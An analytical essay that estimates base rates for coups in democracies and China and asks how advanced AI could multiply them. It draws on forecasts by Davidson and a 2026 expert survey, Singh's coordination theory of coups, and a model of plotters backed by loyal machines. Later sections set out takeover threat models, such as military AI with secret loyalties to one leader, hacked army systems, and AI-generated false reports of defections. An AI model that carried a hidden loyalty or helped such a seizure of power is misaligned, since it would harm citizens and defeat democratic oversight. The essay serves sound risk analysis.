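Greece and Argentina were middle-income countries, much poorer than rich democracies are now. The colonels ruled Greece for seven years, and Argentina had a series of recent coups, which Cebotari and colleagues associate with a higher risk of another. In 1997 Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen at an income above Argentina's in 1975. Thailand's democracy fell at a higher income in 2006.

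France is a harder case, because it was already one of the world's richer countries. In May 1958 army officers in Algiers took control of the city, paratroopers seized Corsica, and the threat of a landing near Paris helped persuade parliament to hand power to Charles de Gaulle. One of Treisman's data sources codes this as the breakdown of a democracy, but he leaves it out because de Gaulle's rise fits none of his categories, which include coups and takeovers by incumbents. In 1961 four generals seized Algiers in a revolt against de Gaulle and gave up within days. France was fighting a colonial war at the time, which few rich democracies have done since, but its wealth alone did not keep a professional army out of politics.

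About 200 Civil Guards stormed Spain's parliament on 23 February 1981 and held its members hostage overnight. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform to oppose them, the other commanders did not join, and the plotters surrendered the next day. Spain had been a dictatorship until 1975, and many of its officers had served under Franco for their whole careers.

When soldiers attempted a coup in Turkey in July 2016, the country had had elected governments for more than thirty years, but it also had a long tradition of military intervention. President Erdoğan urged citizens to resist in a video call on a news channel, and crowds confronted the soldiers. Ward and Beger's models would have ranked Turkey 26th in the world for the risk of a coup attempt that year and 11th for a failed one, although forecasts for 2015 had not marked it as especially high-risk. *Why Democracies Survive*,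 an essay in the *Journal of Democracy* based on breakdowns from 1920 to 2019, names Turkey as one of a few outliers among wealthy states. Its optimism applies only to countries that grew rich through industry. Oil and gas wealth offers less protection. In Qatar, for example, the crown prince deposed his father in 1995.

South Korea is the richest country in the table and has the longest run of elections. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and his military commander banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Soldiers entered the parliament building. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and less than three hours after martial law began, the 190 present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end it. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April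 2025. The court noted that citizens had resisted and that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

This attempt was a self-coup, so it fits the Cline Center's definition but not Powell and Thyne's. The count of conventional coups in rich democracies therefore remains zero, but that count omits a real danger. The outcome also depended on the troops' reluctance to use force against lawmakers, which obedient machines would not have had.

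Military coups account for 44 percent of democratic breakdowns since the early 1800s in one of Treisman's datasets and 51 percent in another. In the Freedom House data, which begin in 1972, they account for only 23 percent, while elected leaders who dismantled democracy from within account for 76 percent. Treisman attributes the shift mainly to the decline of coups, not to an unusual number of takeovers by incumbents. For a rich democracy, a self-coup is therefore a more realistic threat than a military coup, even if self-coups are rare.

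Structural forecasts are poor at detecting this threat. The LSE students' models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. The students explain that their variables cannot capture crises that grow out of political rhetoric and eroding electoral norms. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), also in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have highlighted such risks in Western countries, particularly the United States.

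None of the seven countries had held competitive elections without interruption for fifty years, and in all but France, army officers had taken power by force in the previous fifty years. These cases therefore do not overturn the low estimate for old democracies, but they rule out applying it to every high-income country.

### China

China is not a democracy, so the 1,076 country-years have no bearing on it. It has also had no successful coup since 1950 under Powell and Thyne's rules.

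The alleged plot by Lin Biao, China's defence minister and Mao Zedong's designated successor, is a borderline case. Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, and the authorities later accused him and his son of plotting to kill Mao. Historians still dispute how much Lin knew. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude a plot that surfaces only as a later accusation, but this one could qualify as a conspiracy under the Cline Center's definition.

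In October 1976, four weeks after Mao's death, Premier Hua Guofeng and senior military figures arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, together known as the Gang of Four. Hua was already the head of government, so the arrests were not an attempt to unseat the chief executive. They might still count as a coup under the Cline Center's wider definition, because they removed powerful members of the leadership by force. Very few people carried them out, quickly and with almost no bloodshed, so they are the closest event in modern Chinese history to the coups that worry writers on AI.

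China's own record is too short for a precise estimate of its risk. It had no successful coup in the 76 years from 1950 to 2025. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3 / 76, or 3.9 percent a year, and the Bayesian estimate is 0.5 / 77, or 0.65 percent. Both are more than ten times the figures for old democracies, but only because there is so little data for China.

Comparisons with other countries suggest a lower rate. China's median age puts it in the group with a risk of about 0.2 percent. Cebotari and colleagues found that both highly autocratic and highly liberal governments face a low risk of coups. The LSE students found that the most exposed regimes are those in between, which hold elections but rig them. A strong ruling party can watch its officers closely and reward them for loyalty. This protection can fail, as it nearly did when senior Soviet officials moved against Gorbachev in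 1991.

A long absence of coups is also harder to interpret in an autocracy. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) points out that coups may be rare both where the risk is low and where it is high, so the two situations look the same in the data. One reason is that rulers who fear their armies work hard to control them. The Chinese Communist Party places political officers throughout the armed forces and regularly purges commanders. Its leaders may do this out of habit or because they see a real threat, and the number of coups would be zero in either case.

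## What the numbers give for an AI-assisted coup

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 wants to estimate the chance of a successful coup within ten years in a country that leads in AI. Past coup rates are enough for a first estimate, once the forecaster has chosen which countries and years to use for comparison.

### One calculation from start to finish

The average country's rate of successful coups from 1950 to 2023 was 2.0 percent a year, which gives an 18 percent chance of at least one in ten years. The table repeats the calculation for narrower reference classes, for thirty years, and for two countries at once.

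| Reference class | Yearly rate | One state, ten years | One state, thirty years | Two states, ten years | Two states, thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries, 1950–2023 | 2.0% | 18% | 45% | 33% | 70% |
| All countries, 1990–2026 | 0.9% | 9% | 24% | 17% | 42% |
| All countries, 2011–2019 | 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 10% | 26% |
| Old, mostly rich democracies | 0.046% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

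Most of the drop from 18 percent to half a percent comes from the choice of country. Starting the count in 1990 about halves the ten-year figure. Replacing the average country with an old democracy then divides it by 19. The 2011–2019 row is based on only eight coups.

The rows are alternative estimates, so an error in one does not affect the others. Using the Cline Center's annual rate of 3.6 percent would raise the first ten-year figure from 18 to 31 percent. The last figure would not change, because it comes from a separate count of 1,076 country-years in which no old democracy became a dictatorship. That figure is also uncertain, and at the ceiling of 0.28 percent a year, the risk for one state would be 2.8 percent over ten years and 8 percent over thirty.

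The two-state figures in the last row also need a correction, since the United States is an old democracy and China is not. China's median age suggests a rate of about 0.2 percent a year, or a 2.0 percent chance over ten years and 5.8 percent over thirty. The chance of a successful coup in at least one of the two countries is then 2.4 percent over ten years and 7.1 percent over thirty, with most of it coming from China. If China's rate were instead 0.65 percent a year, as its own short record suggests, the combined ten-year figure would be 6.7 percent. The combined estimate therefore depends much more on a rough guess about China than on what is known about the United States.

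These figures describe coups of every kind in a world without advanced AI, so the United States would face a coup risk of roughly half a percent over the next ten years if AI changed nothing.

### The multiplier that coup data cannot supply

To estimate the risk with advanced AI, a forecaster has to multiply the yearly rate by a number that represents AI's effect. Coup data cannot provide that number, because a statistical model estimates the effect of a cause by comparing cases with and without it, and so far no country-year has had AI of the kind Forethought describes. Baker and colleagues can use their more elaborate model to simulate a weaker regime or a more valuable prize for the plotters, but someone still has to decide how much AI would weaken the regime.

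The next table shows how much depends on the multiplier. It starts from 0.046 percent a year.

| Multiplier | Yearly rate | Ten years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.23% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.46% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 20 | 0.92% | 9% | 24% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 21% | 50% |

With a multiplier of 20, an old democracy's coup risk would be about the same as the average country's since 1990. With a multiplier of 50, it would be slightly higher than the average country's since 1950. So even a multiplier that sounds extreme would only give the United States a level of risk that many countries have had.

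Past coups suggest that AI could more than double the rate of successful coups only if it led to more attempts. Worldwide, about half of attempts succeed, so the rate would only double if AI made every attempt succeed. Old democracies could be an exception, because they have had too few attempts for anyone to know what share would succeed. If that share were one in ten, AI could raise the rate tenfold without any increase in attempts.

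### What published forecasts imply

Forecasters who give a probability for an AI-enabled coup implicitly choose a multiplier on the risk without AI. The best-known figure comes from Tom Davidson, in an interview with Gus Docker published as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* and again in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Docker asked about the next thirty years, and Davidson guessed "10% or something". He would have said around 2 percent based on existing political trends, ignoring AI.

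Both numbers are for the United States. The Cognitive Revolution repeats them in its introduction without naming the country, which makes them easy to mistake for worldwide estimates. Besides sudden military coups, Davidson includes company leaders who take over a state and presidents who gradually remove the checks on their power. Powell and Thyne would leave out many of these cases.

A 10 percent risk over thirty years is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.35 percent, since (1 − 0.0035)^30 ≈ 0.9. This is 7.6 times the 0.046 percent yearly rate for old democracies, but less than half the average country's rate since 1990. The comparison with old democracies is fairer than one with a list of coups, because the count of 1,076 country-years would have included the end of a democracy by any route, even a gradual one.

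Davidson puts the risk of a coup without AI at 2 percent over thirty years, or about 0.067 percent a year. The best guesses for old democracies range from 0.046 to 0.093 percent a year, or 1.4 to 2.8 percent over thirty years, so his figure is close to an estimate based only on past cases. Relative to his figure without AI, the multiplier is about 5.

That multiplier is sensitive to single cases. Davidson's main example of a healthy democracy turning authoritarian is Venezuela, which became a democracy in 1958. If an analyst dated the end of Venezuelan democracy after 2008, it could count as the first failure of a democracy more than fifty years old. Counting that failure and including the years since 2008 would make the rate for old democracies 1.5 / 1,502, or 0.1 percent, and Davidson's 10 percent would then imply a multiplier of only 3.5.

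In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson again gives 10 percent for the United States, this time without a time limit, and calls it "very made up". His estimate depends on two uncertain steps. First, someone powerful has to decide to do something egregious, such as building in a secret loyalty, before others have put checks in place. Then the plan has to work technically. At 40 percent each, the two steps multiply to 16 percent. This falls to 10 percent if the conditions he considers fairly likely, such as only a few companies having superintelligent AI, have a combined chance of about 63 percent. He then wonders whether his estimate should be higher, because a company and a president would each have a separate route to power. Two independent routes at 10 percent each would give 19 percent.

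The 10 percent estimate has no time limit, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate. If all of that risk fell within ten years, the rate would be 1.05 percent a year and the multiplier would be 23. The two interviews are still compatible, because Davidson expects the danger to pass. He told Docker that a coup could become almost impossible once AI systems built to preserve the balance of power run the economy, the government and the army. Most of the risk would then fall in the years before that, and a constant 0.35 percent a year is only a convenient average.

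Davidson's figure also partly reflects American politics at the time of the interview. His reasons for 10 percent include the lack of interest in regulating AI companies and the weak constraints on the president. If either changed, his multiplier would presumably change too, even if the technology stayed the same.

Davidson told AXRP that the risk of an executive coup in China is very large, because the leader already has most of the power that such a coup would bring. He added that the coup might just cement the existing system. Coders might then find no event to record, so the 0.2 percent a year for China mostly measures something other than the risk that worries Davidson. Applying the American multiplier of 7.6 to that 0.2 percent gives 1.5 percent a year and 37 percent over thirty years, but there is no good reason to think AI would multiply both countries' risks by the same number.

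The other recent numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts and forecasters with strong track records in May and June 2026. The median expert expects the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay roughly the same through 2040. There are currently two, China and Russia. If AI progresses rapidly, matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees a 25 percent chance of four or more such states and a 5 percent chance of five or more.

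These answers imply a risk for each of the eight large democracies. If their risks were equal and independent, and China and Russia stayed as they are, a 12 percent chance for each country by 2040 would produce a 25 percent chance that at least two become authoritarian and a 6 percent chance that at least three do. The latter is close to the experts' 5 percent, so the two answers are roughly consistent. A 12 percent chance over 14 and a half years is 0.88 percent a year, or 19 times the rate for old democracies.

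This multiplier is higher than Davidson's, but he could accept it without contradiction. The experts were asked to assume rapid progress, whereas his 10 percent includes the possibility of slow progress. The survey also covers any route to authoritarian rule, and India, which is on the list, may well be at higher risk than Germany or Canada. The risks also aren't really independent, since the same technology would reach all eight countries at about the same time.

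| Forecast | Probability | Yearly rate | Multiple of 0.046% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, United States, without AI | 2% in thirty years | 0.067% | 1.5 |
| Davidson, United States, with AI | 10% in thirty years | 0.35% | 7.6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, average large democracy, if AI progress is rapid | 12% by 2040 (derived) | 0.88% | 19 |

The same survey directly compares slow and rapid AI progress, though for a different disaster. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. This fivefold ratio happens to match Davidson's, but both of the survey's scenarios include AI. The estimates for 2030 are 0.08 percent and 1 percent, a ratio of more than 12, so the multiplier depends on the period even within one survey.

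These forecasts are weak evidence. Davidson is one person who chose to study this risk, and people seldom spend years on a risk they consider negligible. The survey panel is broader, but its members have no more experience of AI-enabled coups than he does. The forecasts mainly show what informed people believe, which is that AI multiplies the risk to an old democracy by between 4 and 20.

### How far to move from the starting figure

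Whether a multiplier of 7.6 is too high or too low depends on how much weight the historical rates deserve. The argument for staying close to them comes from research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in 1993 that forecasts based on the frequency of similar past events are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* cites both and applies their advice to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every area.

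AGI has never existed, so Freitas-Groff collected cases that resemble it in some respect. One class is species that became much more capable than those around them, as humans did, measured by how many other species they drove to extinction. Another is seriously proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids. Others cover inventions that looked dangerous, the share of resources that governments and companies control, the damage from existing AI systems, and the share of cars and drugs with serious defects. For each class, he estimated the chance that AGI causes human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control, or both.

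The estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the expected share of resources under AGI control ranges from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is serious, and that this conclusion does not depend on speculation, but that most of the reference classes do not support a probability of doom above one half.

Much of the range comes from choices about how to combine cases. The ordinary average of 10 percent and 0.1 percent is about 5 percent, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1 percent because it gives low numbers much more influence. For the class of newly dominant species, the weighted average for extinction is 6.7 percent and the geometric mean is 0.5 percent. For the share of resources that such species control, the two are 6 percent and 0.014 percent, a more than 400-fold difference from the same cases. Freitas-Groff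 also replaced zeros with the next-lowest value, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and he gave some classes less weight based on intuition.

A further problem is that the estimate depends on what counts as a case, as the dangerous inventions show. Freitas-Groff assumes half an event in one case before counting, much as the estimate for old democracies does with quiet years. This puts the chance of extinction from a new threatening invention between 0.6 and 6.3 percent. The range is wide partly because an analyst can count either single inventions or whole categories of them. Humanity has survived all of them, but counting by category gives fewer cases without a disaster and therefore a higher estimate.

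This method suits coups better than it suits extinction. Past coups resemble an AI-enabled coup much more closely than the extinction of large mammals resembles human extinction, and researchers have recorded hundreds of coups. The highest ten-year figure for one state in the first table is about 40 times the lowest, while Freitas-Groff's highest figure for extinction is about 1,700 times his lowest. A 40-fold range is still wide enough for someone to choose the reference class that suits their conclusion.

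Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side insists on its preferred class and the dispute is never settled. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person must accept to reach a high or low number. In his analysis, the more weight one gives to what humans did to other animals, the more one worries about AI. For coups, the estimate similarly depends on whether one thinks a United States with advanced AI would still resemble old democracies or would start to resemble the average country. Freitas-Groff also discusses an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objects that people appeal to base rates to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff agrees that base rates should be a starting point for discussion.

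Once he has a starting estimate, he favours adjusting it by odds. At 1.4 percent, the odds of a coup within thirty years are about 1 to 72. At 10 percent they are 1 to 9. Raising the estimate from 1.4 to 10 percent requires evidence that is eight times as likely to appear if a coup is coming as if one is not. To reach 50 percent, the evidence would have to be 72 times as likely. An argument that only sounds plausible is much weaker evidence than that, because people have made plausible arguments about many technologies that did not bring down governments.

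The opposing view is that the historical rates come from a period when nobody could have staged this kind of coup. Both Forethought and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* accept that coups have been rare in mature democracies, but argue that AI could remove the need for human supporters. On this view, the 1,076 years without a coup are not evidence that an AI-enabled coup is unlikely.

A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast adds that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them. If so, the average country may be the better guide, because it shows what happens where the obstacles are weaker. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* is a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. It argues that the model makes some routes to a coup more plausible because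 plotters would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption. This supports a multiplier above one but gives little indication of whether it is 2 or 50.

The two sides differ less than they appear to, because "little weight" can itself be given a number. Suppose a forecaster counts each past year in an old democracy as only a fraction d of a year with advanced AI. The estimate 0.5 / (N + 1) becomes

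0.5 / (1,076 × d + 1)

The yearly rate is 0.046 percent with d = 1, which counts the past fully, and 0.46 percent with d = 0.1. Davidson's 0.35 percent corresponds to d = 0.13, so his forecast is equivalent to treating eight years of history as one year of relevant experience. Starting from the world rate since 1990 and giving it the weight of 100 country-years leads to almost the same result, with d = 0.15.

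Setting d to zero discards the history of old democracies. The first formula then gives a risk of 50 percent a year, which is implausibly high, while the second gives the world rate of 0.9 percent a year, or 24 percent over thirty years. Discarding that history does not in itself make the risk high, since the estimate then depends entirely on what the forecaster uses instead. This is a weakness in the argument that the past is irrelevant, because its defenders still need a number and have to take it from another reference class or from intuition.

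### Combining "AI changes little" with "AI changes much"

A single multiplier also hides many forecasters' uncertainty about whether AI will stop advancing or go on to do most or all human work. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of Forethought's report, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would expect power to remain about as concentrated as it has been in the past. But she expects AI eventually to do most or all human work, and power could then become far more concentrated than it has ever been.

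A forecaster can combine the two worlds by weighting each by its probability. Let w be the chance that AI changes much, and H the thirty-year risk of a coup in that case. If AI changes little, the risk stays at 1.4 percent. The overall risk is

w × H + (1 − w) × 1.4 percent

The table gives the result for an old democracy with two values of H.

| Chance that AI changes much | Overall risk if H is 20% | Overall risk if H is 50% |
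|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 4% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 25% | 6% | 14% |
| 50% | 11% | 26% |

Even a small chance that AI changes a lot can account for most of the total risk. If that chance (w) is 5 percent and the risk of a coup in that case (H) is 50 percent, the overall risk is 3.8 percent, and 2.5 percentage points of it come from the case where AI changes a lot. With H still at 50 percent, the two cases contribute equally when w is 2.7 percent. The base rate therefore makes up most of the estimate only for someone who is more than 97 percent sure that AI changes little, or who thinks H is much lower than 50 percent.

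Improving the coup data therefore has limited value for this forecast. With w at 25 percent and H at 50 percent, doubling the historical risk from 1.4 to 2.8 percent raises the total by only one point, from about 14 to 15 percent. Doubling w instead raises the total to 26 percent. Defenders of base rates are right that a large multiplier needs strong evidence, but the average multiplier can be fairly large even if no one is confident that AI changes much. In this example, the forecaster sees a 75 percent chance that the multiplier is 1 and a 25 percent chance that it is about 50, which gives an average of about 13.

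Several such mixtures give Davidson's 10 percent. One is an 18 percent chance that AI changes much, with H at 50 percent, and another is a 46 percent chance, with H at 20 percent. Two people who agree on 10 percent may therefore disagree about both the chance that AI changes much and the value of H, and they would respond differently to the same news.

Years without a coup would lower w only slowly. Suppose w is 25 percent, H is 50 percent, and the risk is spread evenly over the thirty years. If ten years with advanced AI pass without a coup, w falls only to 21 percent, because a decade without one is quite likely in both worlds. Evidence about the technology and who controls it could change w much faster. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who give a 30 percent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon system by 2030. An army of such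 weapons under one person's command might make a coup possible, though a single one would not. Davidson would also watch how far the leading AI companies pull ahead of the rest, how much of the government and the armed forces AI takes over, and whether legislators and judges can see how officials use it.

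## How coups succeed, and what changes if AI replaces soldiers and officials

How much to multiply the historical coup rate to account for AI depends on what has decided coups so far. If the side with more firepower usually wins, AI matters mainly as a source of firepower. If plotters win because other soldiers expect them to win, AI could matter more, since a plotter with enough obedient machines would not need to convince other soldiers that the coup will succeed.

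### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh makes the best-known case that expectations decide coups. He compiled a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. His case studies cover seven attempts in Ghana and the August 1991 attempt in the Soviet Union.

Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that they chose the side that seemed likelier to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the decision. Singh therefore rejects an older theory that treats a coup as an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. He also rejects the theory, associated with Luttwak's handbook, that a coup is a battle won by the faster and better-organised side. The two sides seldom fight to the end, because both want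 to rule the country and a civil war would ruin it. A review of Singh's book describes both theories (Orbach (2017), *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*).

This makes a coup a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh analyses it using the battle of the sexes, a standard game theory example in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Two colonels may be in a similar position if one prefers the government and the other prefers the plotters, but both would rather end up on the same side than shoot at each other. Each then stays loyal or defects depending on what they expect the other to do. A government or junta can therefore last for years even if most officers dislike it.

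Plotters try to make victory look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of his book, *Seizing Power*. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is already behind them. A broadcast works better than private phone calls because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Singh took much of his argument about it from Michael Chwe's work, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. On AXRP, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others are on board.

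The bluff can also fail or work against the plotters. In Moscow in 1991, the junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but they persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the junta in large numbers. The junta became almost certain that its troops would disobey and called off the attack on parliament. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newscaster read an anonymous statement. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that the statement wasn't credible, whereas people believe a general who shows his face because he would only take that risk if he expected to succeed.

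### Success by rank

If expectations decide coups, plotters should succeed more often when other officers readily believe them. Singh sorted attempts by their leaders' rank, and Hale (2018) reports the results in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) later sorted 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 in a similar way, separating those led by officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and service chiefs, from those led by all other officers, whatever their rank.

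| Source | Leaders of the attempt | Success share |
|---|---|---|
| Singh | Generals | Almost 70% |
| Singh | Majors to colonels | Just over 40% |
| Singh | Junior officers and enlisted men | Under 30% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Officers in the political elite | 76.4% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | Other officers | 29% |

Sutton objects that higher rank may bring more hard power. The objection is fair, although colonels and majors directly command the fighting units. Rank could also work through obedience. Hale points out that when the top commanders lead a coup, the officers below them just carry out orders as usual, so nobody has to guess who will win.

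Turkey's record fits Singh's coordination theory fairly well. In February 1962, Colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war. *What makes coups outside the chain of command in Turkey succeed* (Aslan 2020) compares this attempt with three others that officers launched outside the chain of command, in 1960, 1963 and 2016. Only the 1960 coup succeeded, and Aslan concludes that the four cases significantly support the theory.

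Orbach accepts the theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. In July 1944 the plotters against Hitler told other officers that the whole army had joined them. Once officers learned that Hitler was alive, the claim was no longer credible, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Such shared beliefs limit what plotters can bluff about. In an old democracy, the constitution probably has a similar effect, because few officers would believe a general who said the whole army had turned against it.

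Of all 477 coup attempts, 48 percent succeeded. If AI gave every plotter the advantages of an elite officer, the success rate would rise to about 76 percent, or 1.6 times as high. A much larger increase in the number of successful coups would therefore have to come mostly from more attempts.

### A model of who joins

Baker and colleagues turn the coordination theory into a model they can fit to data. Each country-year has a value b, the benefit of taking part in a successful coup. If b is zero or less, nobody attempts one. If b is positive, an attempt begins, and every potential participant decides whether to join. Baker and colleagues call these people citizens, but they can equally be officers.

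A is the share of people who join the coup, from 0 to 1, and θ is the regime's strength. The coup succeeds when A ≥ θ. A regime with θ below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everyone does. When θ is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on how many people join.

People who join a successful coup gain b, and those who join a failed one lose 1. Each person has a private estimate of θ and joins if that estimate is below some cutoff. In the simple version of the model, these estimates are almost exact.

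To find the cutoff, consider someone who is just undecided. They cannot tell whether their own estimate is higher or lower than most other people's, so every value of A between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to them. The chance that A reaches θ is then 1 − θ. Joining breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − θ) × b = θ

Solving for θ gives the strongest regime that a coup can topple:

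θ* = b / (1 + b)

Suppose that b = 1, so the gain from winning equals the loss from failing. Then θ* is 0.5, and a regime with a strength of 0.6 survives. It would fall if 60 percent of people joined, and all of them would gain, but each stays home for fear that too few others will join. If b rises to 3, θ* rises to 0.75, so everyone joins and the regime falls, even though its strength is still 0.6.

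Baker and colleagues estimate how conditions in the previous year affect the benefit of a coup and the regime's strength. Higher income, faster growth, an older regime and more democracy reduce that benefit. Their estimates imply that, at the average level of risk, doubling income per head would lower the yearly chance of a coup event, including conspiracies, from about 7.8 to 6.2 percent. They know much less about what makes a regime strong, because only the 398 country-years with a coup event provide information about this.

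They then change one condition at a time by one standard deviation and recalculate the history of 5,076 country-years. For democracy, one standard deviation is seven points on the 21-point Polity scale.

| Change | Country-years with a coup event | Country-years with a success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 398 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 | 163 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 173 |

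Coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to protect themselves from their armies, is associated with a higher number of successful coups. Baker and colleagues suggest that rulers adopt such measures because they are already in danger, so this result does not show that the measures backfire. More reliable information has almost no effect on success. It mainly prevents popular coups that fail, reducing them from three to about one.

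In the model, everyone's private estimate is honest and no plotter can bluff, which leaves out the tactic that Singh considers most important. The small effect of better information in the model is therefore weak evidence about what AI-generated propaganda might do.

Second, Baker and colleagues assume that attempts depend only on the benefit, so in their model a weaker regime loses more often but does not attract more plotters. The number of coup events stays at 398 in the last two rows because of this assumption, not the data.

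*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) assumes the opposite, that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. Under this assumption, more plotters act against a weaker regime, but the share of attempts that succeed barely changes. Capozza's model better fits the decline in coups after 1990, because attempts became much rarer while the share that succeeded showed no matching trend.

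### What loyal machines do to the model

Suppose a plotter controls machines that can do the work of a share m of the potential participants. The coup now succeeds when A + m ≥ θ, so the humans only have to supply θ − m. The same reasoning as before gives a new threshold:

θ* = m + b / (1 + b)

With b = 1 and a regime strength of 0.6, the coup fails without machines. With m = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.7, which is above the regime's strength, so the coup succeeds. The machines supply only a third of the force required, but they make joining safer, so everyone joins. With m = 0.6, the plotter wins even if nobody joins.

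The constants that Baker and colleagues fit to the whole panel give a rough size for the effect. In their simplest model, 45 percent of coup events succeed. Adding m to the threshold raises the success rate to about 53 percent if m is 0.2, 64 percent if it is 0.5 and 80 percent if it is 1. These numbers are only illustrative, because Baker and colleagues fix the spread of regime strength at 1 instead of estimating it.

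The historical success share is a reasonable guide while m is small, because it reflects thousands of decisions by soldiers and officials to join a coup, resist it or wait. Once m exceeds θ, those decisions no longer affect the outcome, which then depends on whether the machines work and what opposes them. Past coups provide almost no evidence about either.

Automation could also lower θ. Davidson said on AXRP that it would be enough for a plotter if 10 percent of the army's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Those inactive systems would have replaced soldiers who might have defended the government.

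AI could help plotters even before it replaces any soldiers. Orbach expects future coups to be won by the side that gains allies in the media and makes the other side's news look fake, since neither side can silence the other any more. An AI system could quickly produce many false reports of defections. If only the plotters had such a system, a larger share of coup attempts would succeed, but the government could use similar systems to deny the reports or invent its own.

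### Why Forethought thinks rich democracies would lose their protection

Forethought says military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In Singh's terms, these countries are in the most stable kind of equilibrium, because few officers want a coup and an officer who did want one would expect to act alone.

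Forethought argues that military AI would remove this protection and gives four ways in which it could happen:

- The army could buy systems that give too much weight to the orders of one leader.
- A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys.
- A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else could seize control of the army's machines.
- A group could secretly build an army of its own, which would not require the state to automate anything.

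The first part of the argument has some historical support. Plotters have rarely attempted military coups in mature democracies, which suggests that soldiers' loyalty prevents coups mainly by deterring attempts. In the Soviet Union in 1991 and South Korea in 2024, doubts about whether troops would obey, or the troops' own reluctance, helped defeat attempts that had already begun. If obedient machines removed that obstacle, the main effect would probably be more attempts, though a larger share of them could also succeed. Coup data cannot test the second part, which is a forecast that armies will deploy such machines and that one person could control them.

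The case for self-coups is similar but depends more on officials. Davidson points out that a leader who wants to dismantle the checks on his power has to offer supporters a plausible ideology, and that some of them will refuse to carry out awful policies. AI systems could do the same work and refuse far less often. Davidson adds that US soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law, but that under current law it might be legal to program military robots simply to obey the president. This would make self-coups more tempting and more likely to succeed. There is good evidence that leaders need cooperative officials, but any estimate of how many AI could replace is still a guess.

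However, Forethought may overstate how much soldiers protect rich democracies from coups. These countries also have courts that people obey, elections that offer a legal way to power, and few citizens who would gain from a coup. AI would not remove all of these protections at once. In Baker and colleagues' model, wealth and democracy lower the risk of a coup mainly by making one less worthwhile. Loyal machines would not change that unless AI also made control of the state more valuable.

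### Defenders would have AI too

If the government has machines worth d, the threshold becomes m − d + b / (1 + b), and equal forces cancel out. The attempt rate and the success share could then stay near their historical levels. Forethought accepts much of this, saying that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. Its argument therefore relies on one group being far ahead.

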